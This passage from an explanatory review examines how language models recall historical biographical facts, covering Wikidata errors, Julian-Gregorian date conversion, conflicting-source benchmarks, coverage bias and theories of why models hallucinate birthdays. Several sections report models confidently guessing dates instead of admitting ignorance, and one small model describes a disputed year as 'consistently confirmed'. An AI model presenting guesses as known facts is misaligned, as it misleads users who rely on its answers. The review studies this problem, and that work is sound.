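The first example comes from a complaint on Wikimedia Phabricator about the query service's date conversion. The third comes from the GDELT Project's *Knowledge Graphs Over Wikidata & Wikipedia*, which found 9 February in Gulia's English Wikipedia article and 21 February in Wikidata. GDELT doesn't mention calendars, but the 12-day difference matches the gap between the Julian and Gregorian calendars in 1874.

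Converting a birth date from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar can change the year. In the nineteenth century, anyone born in the last 12 days of a Julian December was born in January of the next year by the Gregorian calendar. This affects about one birthday in thirty, so scoring only the year doesn't entirely avoid the problem. The start of the year also varied. England began its year on 25 March until 1752, so records from the time put Washington's birth in 1731. A reader's comment on the FactGrid blog lists 13 starting dates for the year used with the Julian calendar.

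Repeated copying can make the error grow. Luther died on 18 February 1546 in the Julian calendar, which the query service returns as 28 February. If someone saves that date in another database and labels it Julian, the next export gives 10 March, and the one after that gives 20 March. Display faults have also led editors to enter numerous incorrect dates in Wikidata, according to a report on Wikimedia Phabricator. In the report's example, the site labelled Galileo's Gregorian birthday, 25 February 1564, as Julian.

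For people from places that still used the Julian calendar, a tester can accept both the Julian and Gregorian dates. This would hardly help a model that guesses, because a random day in the right year would have a 2 in 365 chance of matching instead of 1 in 365.

### Questions with two answers

Some facts have no single agreed value. Li found that Wikidata gives only one claimant as the country for contested territories such as Crimea. A birth year that historians dispute may also appear as a single value without qualification.

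Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models know about such disagreements. Their benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions on which sources conflict. They built it by using a language model to search web pages that a standard quality filter would discard for pairs with incompatible values for the same fact. A second model wrote two questions for each of 4,127 conflicts, one naming the subject and one describing it through clues. An automated web search then looked for independent support for each value, and human reviewers made the final selection. The 1,094 questions cover only about 400 separate disagreements, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions.

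The test was closed-book. Models were instructed to give every value they recalled if reputable sources differed, to give one value if they knew only one, and to say so if they knew none. An answer counted as complete if it included all the reference values, partial if it included only some, and failed if it included none or contradicted them.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
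| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.9% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.2% | 38.0% | 56.8% |

The strongest models of the 32 almost always gave at least one reference value, but they reported the disagreement only about half the time, even when invited to in the prompt. They would probably report it less often when asked an ordinary question. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers, including its own, and agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of a sample of answers from four models.

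Frederick Douglass, for example, was born into slavery and didn't know his exact date of birth. The reference values for his birth year are 1817 and 1818. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, gave both years when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it gave only 1818 and described that year as consistently confirmed. Reasoning usually helped larger models, however, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points.

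Pan and colleagues also counted the web pages that supported each value. Models gave complete answers more often when more pages supported the less common value, while more pages for the dominant value mainly meant fewer failures and more partial answers. This is only a correlation, and the counts come from one public collection of web text because most developers don't disclose their training data. But it fits the explanation that models often leave out the less common value because they have rarely seen it.

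A partial answer isn't always a fault, though. For Mother Teresa's date of birth, the reference values are 26 and 27 August 1910, and 18 of the 32 models gave both. Their answers typically explained that she was born on the 26th but regarded the 27th, when she was baptised, as her true birthday. A model that gave only the 26th also answered correctly. Some of the published questions in *Blind Men and the Elephant* are much worse. One asks which city reports cite as the birthplace of the 44th US president, and lists both Honolulu and Mombasa as answers. The Mombasa claim is a conspiracy theory, but a model that leaves it out and correctly names only Honolulu gets only partial credit.

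The scores are also weak evidence about historical biography in particular. News and public information make up 39% of the questions, and Pan and colleagues give no separate results for dates of birth. For the broader group of people, organisations and events, the average share of complete answers was 38.7%, the highest of the five fields they highlight.

### People with no Wikidata item

Many people in historical sources have no Wikidata item. *Machine Learning Assisted Conversion of Biographical Records Into Wikidata Triples* (Baránek, 2026) found no item for more than 25% of the entries in a biographical dictionary of the Bohemian lands. *KE-MHISTO* (Graciotti, Piano and colleagues, 2025) found none for 30% of the names of people, places and other things in nineteenth-century English-language music periodicals, and none for 28% of those in Italian ones.

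Automatic searches can misjudge the share of people who have no Wikidata item. In *Towards a Brazilian History Knowledge Graph* (2024), a program found no item for 2,590 of the 6,890 people in a Brazilian biographical dictionary, or 38%. The researchers then checked by hand 25 people the program had failed to match and 25 it had matched. They could find items for about 30% of the first group, while 16% of the second group had been matched to the wrong item and had no correct one. If these error rates hold for the whole dictionary, the errors nearly cancel out and about 36% of the people have no item, although samples of 25 allow only a rough estimate.

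*Lost and Found* tested whether language models could help fill gaps in Wikidata. Graciotti and colleagues chose people mentioned in English-language music periodicals from 1823 to 1900. Of these people, 492 had a Wikidata item and 113 did not. They asked six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, for each person's gender, given name, family name, occupation, country of citizenship and date of birth. These were the most common properties for people in Wikidata, apart from the one that marks them as human.

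This test gave the models documents, unlike the tests of closed-book recall. The main prompts included the sentence that named the person and three passages that one of six retrieval systems had selected from the periodicals. The researchers also ran a version without the passages to measure how much the passages helped.

The models did very well on gender and family name, reasonably well on occupation and citizenship, and badly on date of birth. A model can read both a gender and a family name from the words "Miss Orton" in a concert review, but dates of birth are much harder to find there. Even the researchers, who searched the web as well as the periodicals, found a date for only 17 of the 113 people without an item. The prompts didn't tell the models that they could answer "unknown", and any date the models gave for the other 96 people counted as an error.

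The reference values for these people also need checking. The researchers' record for the soprano Agnes Larkcom gives 1865 as her year of birth, but their source for her is a list of "highly commended" names in *The Musical Times* of 1876. She would have been about 11 then, which is possible but young enough to raise some doubt about the date.

### Whom a sample from Wikidata represents

In August 2026, women made up 28.7% of the people with a recorded gender in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*. The share is lower for earlier periods. Laouenan and colleagues found a minimum of about 5% to 10% for people alive around 1750.

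Part of this imbalance exists because women historically had less access to the careers that made people notable, but Wikidata adds to it. In the music periodicals, 27% of the mentions of men and 55% of the mentions of women referred to someone without a Wikidata item. A test limited to people with items would therefore reduce women's share of the mentions from 15% to about 10%.

Coverage also varies by region. Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of the citizenship statements in the August 2026 data but 14% of the world's population, a ratio of nearly four, although the study itself gives 5.5. Today's population is a poor baseline for historical figures, but editors' interests clearly affect coverage. Czech, for example, is listed for 7.4% of the people with a recorded language, while Czech speakers make up about 0.15% of the world's population. *Filling in the Blanks?*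 (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata, notes that most editors work on a few subjects that interest them.

A random sample of philosophers from Wikidata can therefore show how well a model recalls the philosophers editors have recorded, but not how well it recalls everyone who wrote philosophy in the nineteenth century. The missing people are probably more obscure on average, so recall for everyone is likely to be lower than the sample suggests. Each extra condition for inclusion, such as a known date of birth or articles in nine languages, further narrows the group the sample represents.

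Missing items can also bias comparisons between groups. If women have to be more prominent than men before an editor creates an item, a model may recall the women in a sample better because they are more famous. Giving the women more weight in the average wouldn't correct this, because the less prominent women would still be missing. A tester could instead start from a printed biographical dictionary or a set of periodicals, include the people who have no Wikidata item, and establish their details by hand.

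### Better reference answers

The most useful improvement is a second source that doesn't depend on Wikidata or Wikipedia. Library catalogues may not qualify, because Wikidata editors often import data from them. The German parliamentary speakers' items, for instance, have many links to the German national library's authority file, so agreement between the two may only mean that one copied the other. Parish registers and scholarly biographies are slower to consult but provide better evidence. For a large test, a researcher could check a random sample against them and estimate the error rate for the rest.

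When good sources disagree, the reference answer should accept any date they support. For Douglass's birth year, either 1817 or 1818 should count, and a model that mentions both could earn extra credit. For an uncertain date, a range may be fairer than a single year. The researcher should set the range from the historical evidence before seeing the model's answers. Some dates are too vague to test, and *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* excludes any that are less precise than a century.

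Influences and fields of work need expert review, because no database is likely to list them all. The review could follow Laouenan and colleagues' manual check, in which two people assess each value independently and a more experienced researcher settles any differences. The reviewers shouldn't know which values came from a model.

Reviewing even a modest sample could change the result considerably. If historians examined 100 of the philosophers' 385 unmatched influences and judged 40 of them correct, the estimated precision would rise from 9% to about 46%, with a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 53%. If they judged only five correct, it would rise to about 14%, and most of the unmatched influences would be errors.

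## Why models guess the dates of little-known people

Errors in Wikidata are too rare to explain most of the wrong dates in these tests, and models often gave a date when they could have left the answer blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, including 1 January, although Kalai was born in the autumn.

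Kalai and colleagues call a birthday an arbitrary fact because nothing else about a person determines it. A model that hasn't learned the day and month can't work them out, and has one chance in 365 of guessing them. From this, they derive a minimum error rate that depends mainly on the share of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training data.

### Birthdays that appear once

The count is the singleton rate:

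singleton rate = people whose birthday appears exactly once / all training examples about birthdays

The explanation builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a person's birthday appears in only one training example, that example would have been new to a model trained on all the others. The share of such examples therefore estimates the chance that the next example will also be new.

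Suppose the training text gives the birthdays of 100 people, 20 of them once and the other 80 twice each. That makes 180 examples and a singleton rate of 20/180, or 11%. If someone asks for a birthday, and people come up in questions as often as in the text, there is about an 11% chance that the text doesn't contain the answer. Nearly all the model's guesses will be wrong, so about 11% of its answers will be wrong overall. If the 80 better-known people appeared ten times each, the singleton rate would be 20/820, or 2.4%.

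A model that had memorised its training text would get all 100 birthdays right, including those of the 20 people. Its errors would be on people who never appeared in the text. The 20 are used only to estimate how many such people there are likely to be.

The rate also gives more weight to people the text mentions often. Boudourides took philosophers from a list and counted each one once, however obscure. A test like that can have a much higher error rate than one would expect from the singleton rate.

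### The lower bound and its conditions

For *N* training examples, and at least *E* wrong answers to each question, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays *E* is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point. The third term is nearly 500 percentage points with 180 examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the illustration above. The term falls to 12 percentage points with a million examples and 1.5 with 100 million. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

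The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/364, δ is the difference between their total probability and their share of the text. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the predictions, and training would normally make that change.

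Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate when writing answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether answers are correct. Suppose a model has to sort birthdays into true and false, where half are true and half are random false ones. For people missing from its training text, it can do no better than chance, an error rate of 50%. Nearly every birthday it writes for these people will therefore be wrong.

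The theorem assumes that every date is equally likely and that people's birthdays are independent of one another. It also assumes error-free training text, which no real model has, but mistakes in the text should only add to the model's errors.

Kalai and Vempala proved the original version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), which didn't include questions or "I don't know" answers. Under some of its assumptions, a correction term grows with the amount of training text until the bound guarantees nothing. *Innovation* (2026) gives another bound that holds for any amount of training text. It shows that a model that makes statements beyond that text must make false ones at a comparable rate.

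A model can avoid giving wrong birthdays by answering "I don't know" about everyone it hasn't read about. Ordinary text rarely contains such replies, so this model is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, which makes δ large and removes the lower bound on errors. After a model has learned to predict text, developers can train it to abstain. The bound also doesn't cover a model that can look up a birthday in outside documents, although that model must still guess or abstain when the search finds nothing.

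The bound also doesn't cover facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why training should lead to errors about them, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops that idea, arguing that a model with too little memory to store every fact exactly does best by being as confident in some falsehoods as in facts. In one experiment, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to recognise a set of random 15-letter strings. The more strongly training rewarded them for recognising every string in the set, the more strings they accepted from outside it.

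### Scoring that rewards a guess

Developers can train models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

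OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the same argument, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

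o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50%, as in Ellinger and Groh's scoring, and nine points at a threshold of 90%.

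The argument is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test it by training the same model under both scoring rules. Some developers also seem to resist the incentive. In Li's test, Claude models usually declined when they couldn't answer correctly, while GPT-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini almost always guessed.

### Films and invented biographies

If the theory is right, a model trained on more facts that appear only once should make more false statements. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using data in which they controlled how often facts were repeated.

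Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example was a line from the film database IMDb with an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, used it to generate 10,000 new lines, and counted the false ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lines rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the theorem because the models' calibration also worsened as the singleton rate rose.

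They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies with seven details each, including a name, a date of birth and an employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with lower rates learned faster and made fewer false statements. However, the number of training examples stayed the same, so more repetition also meant fewer different people to learn about, which alone would make the task easier.

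Miao and Kearns also deliberately repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, with a singleton rate of 27.65%. The share of false statements from T5-small, the smallest model, fell by about 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased the share, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

These figures are for biographies the models wrote without being asked a question. Miao and Kearns think repetition helped because the models wrote more often about facts they had learned well. Repetition would probably help much less in a test on philosophers, where the tester chooses the names. When they asked T5-small for particular details, late repetition left its accuracy roughly unchanged, while ordinary training continued to improve it.

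### When true and false details appear

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues tracked what a model could recall at each stage of training. They invented 64,000 people, each with a date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city, and trained a small model (44 million parameters) only on biographies of these people.

The biographies used 25 sentence patterns for each kind of detail. For each person, the researchers trained the model on 20 patterns and tested it on the other five, so it couldn't succeed by memorising sentences. Their settings work out to about 32 biographies per person.

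The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each city, university or other value was. Its performance then stopped improving for a while, at the level expected of a model that has learned these frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to connect people with their own details only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

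Performance didn't change during the plateau, but the network was developing the connections that carry information from a name to an answer. To test whether these connections mattered, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training and gave the new model the attention patterns of a trained one, which determine which earlier words the model uses at each step. The plateau disappeared.

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. During the plateau, it spread its predictions for them across the possible values, which was the best it could do. Soon after, as it began to learn the real details of people in the training data, it also began to predict specific wrong details for the unseen people. It was less confident about them than about the people it had learned about, so confidence could help identify some of the guesses.

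In another run, the researchers used 128,000 people and made 8,000 of them "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. At the end of training, the model gave the right details for the celebrities but was right only about half the time for everyone else. Going by the study's settings, training had included about 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each other person. A model can therefore get a fact wrong even when it appeared about 11 times in training. A larger model would probably need fewer repetitions, but it would also have far more to learn than six details per person.

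Further training on obscure people isn't an easy remedy. When Zucchet and colleagues trained the finished model on new people, it lost much of what it knew about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented this loss.

### Guessing a country from a name

A model with no information about a person beyond their name is much more likely to guess their country correctly than their full date of birth. There are thousands of possible birth dates, even for people born within the same 50 years. There are far fewer countries, a handful of them account for many of the philosophers, and the name often narrows the choice further.

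*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates recall from guesses of this kind, partly by asking models about people who don't exist. GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, was given a sentence to complete about the citizenship of the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi, and it answered "Japan". Llama 2 7B gave South Korea as the citizenship of the invented Ha Songmin. If these people had been real, both answers would probably have been right, and a test against Wikidata would have counted them as recall.

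Some models can also use what they know about other people. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that predicts nationality by having language models list famous people with the same name, then taking a vote among their nationalities. For "Tanaka", a model might list the Japanese politician Kakuei Tanaka. A model could do something similar for a philosopher named Fischer without having learned anything about Kuno Fischer.

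Names can mislead. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the example of "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. Historical names are also a problem because they suggest a language more than a state. "Fischer" looks German, but a person with that name could have been a citizen of Prussia, Baden, Austria or Switzerland. "Lassalle" looks French, but Ferdinand Lassalle was Prussian. Guessing from names should therefore work better when the matching rule accepts "Germany" for Prussia.

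The error bound assumes that a model has no reason to prefer one unseen answer to another. It doesn't apply to citizenship in the same way as to birthdays, because names and nationalities have patterns, while birthdays have almost none. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the bound's assumption to study scientific discovery, since patterns in chemistry make some new formulas more likely than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training data with more singletons led to more correct proposals that the models had never seen.

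Birthplaces fall in between. A name may suggest a country or region but rarely a particular town, which fits the low birthplace scores when the matching rule required the town itself. Zucchet and colleagues gave their invented people 800 possible birthplaces and about 75,000 possible birth dates, but they reported results averaged across all six details, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model learned the dates last.

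### Birth years as positions on a scale

The people a philosopher studied with, or the events in a biography, also suggest roughly which years the person lived in, but not the day and month of a birth or death. There is some evidence that models combine such clues into an approximate position in time.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for this position inside Llama 2 13B. The model converts each name into a list of 5,120 numbers, called activations, as it processes the text. The researchers asked the model for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people listed in Wikidata and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They then looked for combinations of activations that predicted the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

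Seven combinations were enough to explain 91% of the variation in the model's answers (R² = 0.91). Even so, if the standard deviation of the birth years were 100 years, predictions based on these combinations would typically be off by about 30 years.

Heinzerling and Inui then changed the activations to test whether this would affect the model's answers. The model normally gave the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year correctly, as 1902. As they increased one of the combinations, its answer changed to 1929, then 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012. Reducing the combination lowered the answer to 1882. Across 100 other people, the size of the change and the resulting year had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that the year never moved the wrong way. The answers jumped between certain years instead of changing smoothly.

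The same changes that altered the model's answer for the birth year also shifted its answer for the year of death, which makes sense, but they affected unrelated quantities too. Part of what the researchers found may therefore be a general scale from small to large numbers.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama-2-7B with a stricter test. They asked the model to complete "was born in 19" in 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. They then replaced one combination of activations with its value for another person. If the model relied on that combination for the birth year, its predicted decade should have moved to that person's decade.

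The combination that fitted the true birth years most closely had no effect on the answer, so a network doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can extract from it. A combination fitted with a penalty on large weights reduced the typical distance between the model's answer and the second person's decade from 3.7 decades to 2.7, and one trained specifically to change the answer reduced it to 2.5. A single scale therefore controls only part of the model's answer.

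The scale could explain why some models place people in roughly the right period but give the wrong year. It doesn't include the day or month, so a model that relied on it would have to find those elsewhere or make them up. That fits Ellinger and Groh's finding that reducing dates to the year often made them correct. But neither experiment tested whether wrong answers about little-known people come from this scale, and the model clearly had more exact information about Popper.

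The scale may also be less precise for earlier periods. *The Other Mind* (2025) examined how ten models represent year numbers. Early layers placed years on a roughly logarithmic scale, and deeper layers in some models arranged them by their distance from a reference year. If that reference year is close to the present, 1824 and 1831 would be closer together than 1994 and 2001, and easier to confuse. Applying this to birth years is a guess, since the study tested year numbers, not people. Related work often covers only recent history. For example, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar line of years in five languages, but only from 1990 to 2024.

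### Counting dates in the training text

The work on birth years used real people, but they were either well known or born in the twentieth century. The experiments on repetition used films and invented people. So for obscure historical figures, the link between a wrong date and how often the date appeared in training is still an inference. Boudourides's results can't be used to test this, because OpenAI hasn't published the training text of gpt-4.1-mini.

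A researcher could test this with a model whose training text is public, by counting the passages that give each philosopher's date of birth and then asking the model for the date. Counting would be difficult because the same date can appear in several formats, or in either the Julian or Gregorian calendar, and a passage may be about someone else with the same name. The researcher would also have to decide whether to count every copy of a Wikipedia article that appears on hundreds of websites, since the copies repeat the date without adding an independent source.

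For people whose dates never appear in the training data, the model should get the day and month right about once in 365 attempts, but it may get the year right more often than chance. For people whose dates appear ten or a hundred times, the theorem gives no reason to expect errors. If the model still got many of those dates wrong, the likely causes would be limited capacity or, as in Calderon and colleagues' test, facts it had stored but couldn't recall.
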